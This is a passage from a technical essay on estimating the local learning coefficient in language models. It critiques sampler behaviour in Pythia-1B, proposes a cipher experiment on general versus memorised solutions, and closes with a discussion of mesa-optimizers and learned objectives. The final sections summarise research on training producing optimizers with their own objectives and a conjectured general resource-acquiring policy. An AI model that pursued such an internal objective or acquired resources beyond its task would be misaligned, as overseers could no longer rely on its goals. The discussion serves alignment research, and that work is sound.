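The volume law concerns parameter settings with almost the same loss as the trained model, so it doesn't cover a model whose loss is 5 nats higher. The compression test stops at a rise of 0.5 nats, so it examines a much closer neighborhood than the LLC estimate does. Small models have the same problem. In Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model, the LLC estimate rose by about 58 over training at nβ = 21.7, so the gap between the sampled and trained losses grew by about 2.7 nats.

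### Where the sampler goes

Ji and colleagues measured how far the sampler moves the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B while the model completes strings of nested brackets. At positions where a closing bracket comes next, the fully trained model's top choice was the correct bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too. When the choice was restricted to the four types of closing bracket, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

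They defined a region around each checkpoint in which predictions stay nearly the same. Among other conditions, the average divergence from the checkpoint's predictions can be at most 0.02 nats. They then ran SGLD on five single components and on the full model, at four checkpoints each, with two chains per case, for a total of 48 chains for each group of settings.

| Settings | Median displacement, relative to typical weight size | Chains that ended inside the region | Loss of the final full model after sampling (1.38 before) |
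|---|---|---|---|
| nβ = 1.77, γ from 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| nβ = 636, γ = 100, η = 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| nβ = 636, γ = 100, η = 0.0001 | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| γ = 1,000,000, η = 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The large displacements are a problem because they changed the predictions a great deal, which movement along free directions would not have done. Outside the strongly localized runs, the median divergence was between about 1.6 and 3.5 nats, far above the limit of 0.02. In the first row, the noise in each step was about 100,000 times as large as the contribution of the loss gradient, so the chains were close to a pure random walk.

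The second row shows the opposite problem, a loss that fell below its starting value because the gradient steps fine-tuned the model on the small batch of bracket strings used for sampling. At this step size, the standard estimate was negative in nearly all 24 cases, with a median of −172, and raising nβ to 1,700 lowered the median to −544. Cai's variance-based estimator doesn't subtract the checkpoint's loss, so it would not turn negative for this reason. But it would still describe the models the chain visited, which lie outside the region where predictions stay the same.

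Increasing γ doesn't solve the problem. According to Ji and colleagues, holding displacements to 5% of a typical weight requires a γ of about 700,000. The pull then overwhelms the loss, and the chain samples little more than random noise around the checkpoint. Such samples can still reveal the total curvature, but not which directions the loss constrains.

These tests used plain SGLD on bracket strings, so they don't directly show what happened in the Pythia compression study, which used preconditioned SGLD with γ = 300 on ordinary text. That study's chains probably left the region too. With γ = 300, the parameters can spread by about 0.058 in a flat direction, roughly two to four times the typical weight size implied by the displacements in Pythia-1B, though shorter chains would spread less. The size of the estimates also suggests that the chains left the region, since at nβ = 30 every estimate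 above 0.6 implies an average rise in loss of more than 0.02 nats.

If the sampled models perform almost equally badly at every checkpoint, the LLC estimate is close to nβ times the difference between a constant and the trained model's loss, so it rises as training lowers that loss. In Ji and colleagues' weakly localized runs, the full-model estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the trained model's loss over all 154 checkpoints. From step 2,000 onward, however, a constant sampled loss accounted for only 18% of the variation in the estimates in one version of the task and 49% in the other, so this can't be the whole explanation. Still, an LLC curve that resembles an upside-down loss curve is a reason to suspect this effect.

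### A count without a plateau

To stay close to the checkpoint, Ji and colleagues stopped relying on a chain to find the right region and instead drew random displacements of a chosen size, keeping only those that preserved the model's predictions. At the smaller sizes, they kept nearly all draws, and the loss was almost exactly quadratic. For displacements of 2.5% of the typical weight size, the Fisher information predicted the average loss to within 0.04%.

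The estimate can then be computed from the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix with the quadratic formula, without sampling at each temperature. This calculation covered all 144 components of the model (128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons) at all 154 checkpoints. Resolution here means nβ/γ, with each weight measured relative to the typical weight size in its tensor. At a resolution of 10,000, the main correction beyond curvature was only 0.03% of the estimate.

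The estimate never leveled off as the resolution rose. It should have done so after changing from a measure of total curvature to a count of constrained directions. Each tenfold increase in resolution from 10,000 to 1,000,000 multiplied the typical estimate by about four. The next two tenfold increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4, as the many directions with very small curvature began to contribute to it.

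The components have no clear gap between constrained and free directions. The number of constrained directions depends on the smallest curvature included, so no single value can serve as a component's local learning coefficient, λ, over this range of curvatures. An exact coefficient may still exist, but measuring it could require a resolution fine enough that even the weakest effects on the predictions count fully.

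This could even reverse a comparison between training steps. From step 8,000 to step 143,000, the total curvature of head 7:2 rose by 27%, and so did its low-resolution estimate. Across all components, however, the typical ratio of the high-resolution estimate to total curvature fell to 0.52 times its earlier value. If this head followed the typical pattern, its estimate at a resolution of 1,000,000 would have fallen by about a third, and whether the head became more or less complex would depend on the resolution.

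### Estimates and causal importance

Ji and colleagues found the circuit for the bracket task using interventions, not geometry. Its 26 components encode the tokens, track the open brackets, retrieve the type of bracket that must close next, and turn this into a prediction. To check the tracking step, they removed the directions that carry information about open brackets from the outputs of the components that write this information. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

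They then compared each component's LLC estimate with how much predictions changed when that component's output was set to zero. At the end of training, the component rankings by these two measures had a correlation of 0.64 on synthetic brackets, with 0.51 among the attention heads and 0.80 among the multilayer perceptrons. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16 overall and −0.18 among the heads.

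The natural text had only 177 positions to score, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and nobody had identified the circuit the model uses on it. Changing each output by only 1% still gave a low correlation (0.19), so the difference isn't explained by how harsh it is to remove a whole component. A low estimate on natural text is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter there.

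When the researchers used the same absolute scale for every weight and much smaller displacements, the correlation rose to 0.86 on synthetic brackets and to 0.56 on natural text. Unlike the exact λ, these estimates depend on the choice of coordinates. At a resolution of 10, they ranked the components almost exactly as the trace of the Fisher matrix did (correlation 0.997). Their agreement with interventions is therefore evidence more about curvature than about the number of constraints.

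Across checkpoints, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. The correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own removal effects with the median over all components, so most of the agreement came from changes throughout the model. The compression study has no comparable control, and it compares levels, which shared trends affect even more strongly than changes.

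The high-resolution count was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own removal effects and 0.13 with the median effects. But for components in the bracket circuit, the correlation with their own removal effects was only 0.09. As the circuit strengthened, its effects grew mostly along directions that the data already constrained. This fits the theory, since λ does not depend on how steeply the loss rises along those directions. A count of constraints can therefore miss much of a mechanism's growth after it begins to form.

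A component's estimate can also change when its own weights don't. To find what changed the Fisher trace, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined weights from neighboring checkpoints. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change. Later parts of the network, which determine how its output affects the predictions, accounted for 44%, and earlier parts, which supply its input, for 35%. If researchers measure a general mechanism at one checkpoint and a specialized one at another, the difference between their estimates may therefore come mainly from the rest of the model. Similar hybrids could show how much of the difference comes from the mechanisms themselves.

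### Eight heads that cover for each other

The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly replace one another. Removing all of them together does far more damage than the total from removing each alone. Their LLC estimates show the opposite pattern, since the joint estimate is 3.90, 5.8% less than the sum of the individual estimates, 4.14. Ji and colleagues prove that for a quadratic loss the joint estimate can never exceed the sum, and that it equals the sum only if the components' effects on the predictions are not coupled.

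A difference of 5.8% is compatible with extensive sharing, because the low resolution could be hiding a much larger difference. Suppose eight parameters affect the output only through their sum, so the data impose a single constraint. At high resolution, each parameter measured alone has an estimate of 0.5, and the separate estimates add up to 4. The joint estimate is also 0.5, which is 87.5% below that sum. At a resolution low enough that each parameter alone has an estimate of about 0.0044, the joint estimate is only 5.8% below the sum. The gap shrinks because estimates at low resolution approach total curvature, and the curvatures of the separate parameters always add up exactly to the joint curvature.

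A comparison between a general mechanism and a collection of specialized ones should let all the components of each vary together instead of adding separate estimates. Single-component estimates also can't replace interventions on the whole group. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate removal effects (0.71) but not with changes in the effect of removing all the heads together (0.03).

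### Can both studies be right?

The compression results show that estimates for large models contain a repeatable signal. Within one model, higher estimates usually go with weights that need more precise storage, which would be unlikely if the sampler produced mostly noise. The results also held across models of very different sizes. Such estimates may be useful for following a single training run even if their values are far from λ.

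This signal can appear even if the samples don't stay near the checkpoint. When a model has learned more, its loss can rise further when noise disturbs its weights, and it may also tolerate less rounding. Both measurements would then rise with training, even if neither counted constrained directions. The agreement between them is therefore compatible with the evidence that the sampler moves too far from the checkpoint.

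Comparing two mechanisms relies more heavily on the value of the estimate. Suppose a general and a specialized solution have the same trained loss but different values of λ. If the sampler disrupts both so badly that their sampled losses are also the same, their estimates will be equal. If one solution instead has a lower trained loss and the sampled losses are still the same, that solution will get the higher estimate. This would look like a tradeoff between loss and complexity, even though the estimates differ only because the trained losses do. For the same reason, putting such estimates into the free energy formula can't be expected to give the sample size at which the preferred solution changes.

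The same concern applies to even larger models. Ji and colleagues cite *Patterning in Practice: Debiasing Reward Models with Susceptibilities* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which studies a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a model that scores other models' answers. Susceptibilities, the method named in the title, also rely on models sampled around a checkpoint, so the interpretation of the results depends on whether those sampled models still behave like the original. When a study reports both an ordinary LLC estimate and nβ, readers can roughly check this by dividing the estimate by nβ, which gives the average rise in loss.

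## How to test for a crossover in a large language model

No published study appears to have compared the LLCs of a general and a specialized solution to the same task in a large language model. Carroll and colleagues made this comparison in small regression transformers. Ji and colleagues point out that earlier estimates for large models cover whole models or components whose roles nobody had established independently. They provide an independently identified mechanism, the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B, but don't compare it with another solution to the same task.

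Researchers could run the comparison by fine-tuning (further training a pretrained model on a chosen task), since pretraining a large model dozens of times would be too expensive. They would need to pick a suitable task, produce both solutions, measure the gaps in loss and LLC, and check whether the gaps predict what new training runs do.

### A task with two solutions

The test needs a family of tasks with a general and a specialized solution that experiments can tell apart, and researchers must be able to set the number of tasks M. A substitution cipher is suitable, with each task defined by a key that replaces every letter with another. Each prompt uses one of M keys and shows a few words with their encoded forms, followed by a new word for the model to encode. The general solution takes letter pairs from the examples and applies them to the new word. The specialized solution uses the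 examples only to identify the key, then recalls the rest of the key from memory.

The specialized solution has the lower loss on the listed keys because it can also encode letters that the examples don't contain. Only the general mechanism works on new keys. Some new keys should lie outside the range of the training keys. For instance, if every training key turns vowels into vowels, the test should include keys that turn vowels into consonants.

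A second test is to change one letter pair in the examples of a listed key. A model that uses the examples gives the new letter, while a model that recalls the key gives the old one. Interventions on the model's components should then show that the same components handle listed and new keys. Finding the key's identity in the model's activations is not enough. Ji and colleagues cite work in which a probe can decode variables that trained networks don't use, and other work in which networks match brackets without the expected attention pattern.

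The main choice is how much of the key the examples reveal. If they reveal all of it, memory has no advantage, and if they reveal almost nothing, the general mechanism has little information to use. The most likely failure is a model that mixes the two, copying the letters shown in the examples and recalling the missing ones. It would follow the changed pair and still have the listed keys memorized, so researchers should score shown and missing letters separately.

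### Two solutions in one architecture

Both solutions should start from the same pretrained checkpoint, with the same weights trainable and the rest frozen. Training with a new key in every prompt produces the general solution. To produce the specialized one, researchers can use the M listed keys and ask only for letters that the examples don't contain, so the model can't answer by copying. They then train both models on the ordinary prompts until the loss stops falling, and use the changed-pair test to check that each has kept its mechanism.

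The main choice is which weights to leave free. Freezing the others during both training and measurement has an advantage over measuring the refined LLC of a fully trained model, because the LLC then describes the same learning problem that training solves. The free weights must be able to implement both the general and the specialized mechanism. The result would apply to fine-tuning those weights and might not hold for pretraining.

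Training on the ordinary prompts may remove the general solution. Like ridge regression in the transformers that Carroll and colleagues studied, this solution may not be a minimum of the loss, so researchers should report the gradient at both checkpoints. Stopping training early would preserve the general behavior but would not make the checkpoint a minimum.

### Measuring the two gaps

The easiest way to measure the loss gap is to run both models on the same fresh prompts and average the per-prompt differences in loss. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, measuring their average with a standard error of 0.0001 nats takes about 250,000 prompts. The gap must be in nats per prompt if n counts prompts, and per token if n counts tokens.

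The LLC estimates should use the same prompts and free weights, and the draws should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. Suppose the average rise in loss may not exceed 0.02 nats, the limit Ji and colleagues set for the change in predictions. Because the estimate is nβ times the average rise, an estimate of 1,000 then requires an nβ of at least 50,000.

The range of temperatures is the main choice, and the likeliest failure is that the two solutions change order within it. Holding γ fixed and raising nβ shows whether the order settles. If neither estimate levels off, as happened in Pythia-1B, no single λ will do, but one can still compute a free energy. Its derivative with respect to nβ is the average loss, so adding up the rises gives

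F(n) = nℓ + ∫₀ⁿ ( λ̂(τ)/τ ) dτ

where τ stands for nβ, λ̂(τ) is the estimate at that value and ℓ is the loss of the trained model. The integral is the area under the estimate when one plots it against log τ. Where the estimate is constant, the area grows as λ log n, as in the usual formula. This method compares the solutions at one particular n even if their estimates cross. It treats the Gaussian pull around each checkpoint as the prior, so it leaves out any preference that the real prior has between the two regions.

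### Varying tasks and data separately

Raising M with n fixed leaves fewer prompts for each key. A model might then fail to memorize because it has seen each key too rarely, rather than because the memorizing solution has become more complex. Researchers should therefore test several values of M at each of several values of n.

Experimenters also have to decide what counts as n. If the model trains on each prompt only once, the amount of data and the number of training steps rise together, so experimenters can't separate their effects. Training repeatedly on a fixed set of n prompts avoids this problem. But the model may then memorize individual prompts instead of keys, which is the most likely failure at this step. A high loss on new prompts with listed keys would reveal this memorization.

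For each combination of M and n, training should start from the general solution, the specialized solution and the original pretrained model. If all three end at the same solution, the starting point doesn't matter. If each of the first two models stays where it began, a barrier probably separates the solutions, and the outcome is only weak evidence about which one has the lower free energy. Four values of M, five of n, three starting points and three random seeds make 180 runs.

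### A prediction from invented data

Suppose the cipher experiment gives these measurements:

| Keys M | λ, general | λ, specialized | Loss advantage of specialized (nats per prompt) | Solution that the leading terms favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 600 | 360 | 0.08 | Specialized at every n |
| 64 | 600 | 840 | 0.04 | General up to about 67,000 prompts |
| 256 | 600 | 2,760 | 0.02 | General up to about 1.5 million |
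| 1,024 | 600 | 10,440 | 0.01 | General up to about 16 million |

These estimates are from the highest resolution. For 64 keys at nβ/γ = 100, the estimates were 594 for the general solution and 588 for the specialized one. They were 599 and 801 at 1,000, and 600 and 840 at 100,000. The order reversed between 100 and 1,000 and did not reverse again. Someone who stopped at 100 would have concluded that the specialized solution was slightly simpler.

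The two learning coefficients cross between 16 and 64 keys, or at 40 keys if the specialized solution's coefficient grows linearly with the number of keys. The crossover to a general mechanism is the point where the preferred solution changes, which happens at a different number of keys and depends on the number of prompts, n. With a million prompts, the formula favors the specialized solution at 64 keys and the general one at 256, so the crossover lies between them.

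The next step is to predict a case not used in these measurements. At 128 keys, interpolation gives the specialized solution a λ of 1,480 and a loss advantage of about 0.028 nats over the general solution. The gap in λ is 880, so the critical sample size is about 400,000 prompts. In new runs with 50,000 to 3.2 million prompts, the model should therefore keep the general solution until the sample size reaches about 400,000 and lose it at larger sizes.

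A successful prediction is stronger evidence if a simpler rule fails. One simpler rule assumes the same penalty on memorization for any number of keys. With the gap of 240 from the 64-key case, it predicts a change at about 99,000 prompts. If the new runs change near 400,000 prompts, the growth of λ with M helped predict the result. If they change near 100,000, the loss gap explains the result without that growth.

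The choice of rival explanations matters most at this step. Besides the fixed penalty, they should include the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues and the account in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026). That paper explains the temporary general solution by the order in which a network learns the statistics of its tasks, without using the LLC. In its experiment, the error on new tasks falls at n of about 10⁵ to 10⁶, then rises again from about 10⁷ as the network learns higher-order statistics of the task list. Researchers are most likely to go wrong by adjusting the prediction after seeing the runs, for example by choosing the temperature that gives the best match, so they should fix the temperatures and the definition of a switch in advance.

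### Reading the outcome

| Outcome | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At fixed n, new runs change to the general solution near the predicted M, from every starting point, and interventions find the same components at work on new keys | Supports a crossover to a general mechanism | Loss and λ predicted the change, and separate tests identified the mechanism |
| The general solution has the lower loss and higher λ, and replaces the specialized one near the predicted n | Supports a crossover in the amount of data | This is case A |
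| The specialized solution's λ stays below the general one's at every M, at all high resolutions | Counts against a crossover in λ over the tested range | More tasks don't make the specialized solution costlier than the general one |
| Runs change solution, but the point of change doesn't move when the measured gaps do | Counts against λ as the cause | Something else sets the timing |
| The model drops the general solution as M rises, though the formula favors it | Counts against the prediction | The change goes the wrong way |
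| The LLC rises during training, with no other evidence | Decides nothing | It rises in both case A and case B |
| The order of the two LLCs changes with temperature and doesn't settle | Decides nothing about which solution has the lower λ | The order depends on how finely the estimate resolves the loss |
| The loss on new keys falls, but nobody has traced the components | Decides nothing about the mechanism | A broader collection of narrow rules could have the same effect |
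| Each run ends at the solution from which it started | Decides nothing about free energy | A barrier may keep the runs apart |

A failure to switch is the hardest outcome to interpret, because limited capacity and incomplete training can both cause it. The specialized model shows whether the free weights can store and use all M keys. If its loss is no lower than the general model's at 1,024 keys, limited capacity is the likely obstacle. Repeating the test with more free weights would show whether the limit moves. In a full language model, the same weights also serve other tasks, so memorizing the keys could raise the loss on those tasks. A fine-tuning experiment that scores only ciphers would not measure that increase.

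Longer runs at a constant learning rate, on the same fixed set of prompts, are needed to check whether training was incomplete. If the loss on new keys is still changing when a run ends, the run gives only a lower bound on the switching time. Runs that start from the specialized solution show whether training would keep it once it had formed.

### The calculation at frontier scale

Large language models train on trillions of tokens. Take 10¹³ tokens, and suppose one solution's LLC is a million higher than the other's. The natural logarithm of 10¹³ is about 30, so the higher LLC adds about 30 million nats to the free energy. Spread over 10¹³ tokens, this comes to

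10⁶ × 30 / 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token

Any larger loss gap outweighs the LLC gap. A specialized mechanism that improves predictions by 0.3 nats on one token in 100,000 would be enough to offset it. By this calculation, complexity matters only when solutions have nearly equal loss. A narrow rule for a common kind of text would reduce loss enough to outweigh its complexity, so the pressure toward general mechanisms would act mainly on rare tasks and on tasks that a general rule performs about as well as a collection of narrow ones.

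Such a small loss gap would also be hard to measure. If the difference between two models' losses varied by 0.1 nats from token to token, measuring its average to within 10⁻⁶ nats would take about 10 billion tokens, even if the tokens were independent.

The LLC gap between two solutions in a frontier model is unknown. With a gap of a billion, the threshold would be 0.003 nats per token, which is large enough to matter for many comparisons. The number of tokens may also be the wrong value of n. In the regression experiments, counting training sequences as samples implied that memorization should have taken over much sooner than it did. If gradient training behaved like a Bayesian learner with only 10¹⁰ samples, a gap of a million would give a threshold of 0.0023 nats per token, about 770 times the threshold for the same gap when n is the number of tokens.

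The standard formula also assumes independent samples, but tokens depend on one another. Treating whole documents as the samples reduces this problem. With 10¹⁰ documents of 1,000 tokens each, the total loss stays the same and log n falls from 30 to 23, so the threshold becomes 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token. Dependence within documents therefore has little effect on the threshold. Repetition has a larger effect. If the corpus contains every document ten times, there are only 10¹² distinct tokens, and the threshold rises to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. Near-copies, quotations and documents from a common source have a similar effect but are harder to count.

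### Policies that behave alike

Tests on new tasks work only if researchers can find inputs on which the two solutions differ. Ideally, the LLC would reveal a difference even where the solutions perform equally well. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, looked for such a case in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. They trained convolutional networks, not transformers, to move a mouse to cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere.

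Many networks went through three phases. In the first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability. In the second, it headed for the top-left corner and passed through the cheese on the way if it could. In the third, it went straight to the cheese, wherever it was.

The theory replaces the loss with regret, the difference between a policy's expected reward and the best possible one. Elliott and colleagues prove that the usual form of the free energy formula holds, with whole episodes as the independent samples. The main condition is that an optimal policy almost always receives the best possible reward. Regret fell and the LLC estimate rose at each change of phase, as expected from the formula. The estimates average 28, 126 and 329 in the revised paper. Going to the cheese works in more episodes than going to the corner and has lower regret and a higher LLC, which resembles case A.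 But training covered every cheese position, so the experiment didn't test the third policy on new ones.

The estimates also describe a wide neighborhood. At nβ = 1,000, an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies have an average regret 0.33 higher than the trained policy's, where the maximum reward is 1. The estimate might therefore partly reflect the trained policy's regret. Elliott and colleagues tested for a linear relationship between the two across the phases, and 23 runs gave strong evidence against one (p ≈ 0.0001). The trained policy's regret could still affect the estimates in some other way.

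To compare policies that perform equally well, they estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the second and third policies both have zero regret. In the January 2026 version, the estimates averaged 103 in the second phase and 246 in the third, with spreads of 34 and 149. The abstract of that version concluded that the LLC detects the change even where the policies have identical regret. The revision drops this conclusion and reports that a spike or a change of slope is "frequently visible" at the transition, but that the estimates vary much more than on the full training distribution, both within and between runs.

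A single estimate would often fail to identify the policy, even though the averages differ. A third-phase network one standard deviation below its average would have an estimate of 97, which is below the second-phase average. The difference between the averages is plausible if the third policy still uses its cheese-finding computation when the cheese is in the corner, since changing those weights could then disrupt an otherwise perfect path. In the cipher test, a similar estimate on prompts where both solutions succeed could suggest where to look for a difference, but testing on new keys would still give better evidence.

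### From a general mechanism to an optimizer

Even a successful cipher experiment would not show that training produces optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls a trained model of this kind a mesa-optimizer. Behavior alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer, because a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for a way to do so.

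An induction head is general but has no goal in the ordinary sense. A loose definition of an optimizer might include it, since the head scores earlier positions and copies mostly from the best match. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists. The important cases for safety are systems that can evaluate plans against a stable objective in unfamiliar situations.

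Their compression argument concerns tasks that require a complicated policy. Training tends to favor less complex models, and a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy because it stores how to find good actions instead of the actions themselves. In their example, listing every turn in the solution to a long maze takes a long description, while a program that searches for a path through any maze can be fairly short. A strong enough preference for short programs could therefore produce a general maze solver even if training contained only one maze.

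A second argument concerns the diversity of tasks. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation, and divide the rest among the N situations. Training then chooses x to maximize

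(P − f(x))/N + x

In an invented example, f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and search raises the total for each situation only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 100 situations, search raises it from 100 to 125. With 1,000, the whole budget goes into search, and the total rises from 10 to 100. Search becomes more valuable as N grows because the model needs only one search mechanism for all N situations, just as it needs only one general cipher mechanism for all keys.

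Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and they give several reasons why training might not follow it:

- Gradient descent moves in small steps. A search procedure may bring no benefit until much of it is in place, so training may never reach it.
- A limit on computation favors answers worked out during training over a search at run time. They conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logical circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A model that can store intermediate results between steps faces a weaker limit.
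- Evolution selects genes, which determine the brain only indirectly and so put pressure on its description to be short. Deep learning selects the weights directly and has no such bottleneck.

Another objection to the compression argument is that it concerns program length, and the lookup-table example by Lau and colleagues shows that a shorter program can have the higher LLC (λ). The frontier calculation also limits the argument, because if a collection of heuristics predicts even slightly better than a search procedure, that advantage can outweigh the lower λ of search when there is enough data.

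Elliott and colleagues suggest a related way that training could produce a general but unwanted policy. An agent trained in many environments it can tell apart would do best with a policy tailored to each. But a single policy of acquiring resources may help in most of them and may be simpler to represent than many tailored policies. A Bayesian learner could then prefer the single policy despite its higher regret. The mouse and cheese experiment doesn't test this conjecture, which is based on the free energy formula.

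To show that a general mechanism is an optimizer, researchers would have to find the candidate plans, the scores that the model assigns to them, and the step that makes the chosen action depend on those scores. Changing only the represented objective should then redirect the model. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, so that it might have learned to seek either doors or red things. If the agent searches over plans, changing its target from red things to blue ones should make it find blue things in new mazes. An agent that relied on a set of narrow habits would be unlikely to adapt so well.

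The same target should also explain the agent's choices in many situations, because a model could search for one purpose in one context and another purpose elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Mazes would therefore suit a crossover test for optimizers better than ciphers would. The general solution would be a search procedure, and the specialized one would be a set of memorized routes. The LLC could help predict which solution training would keep, but only interventions on the plans and their scores could show that the general solution was a search.
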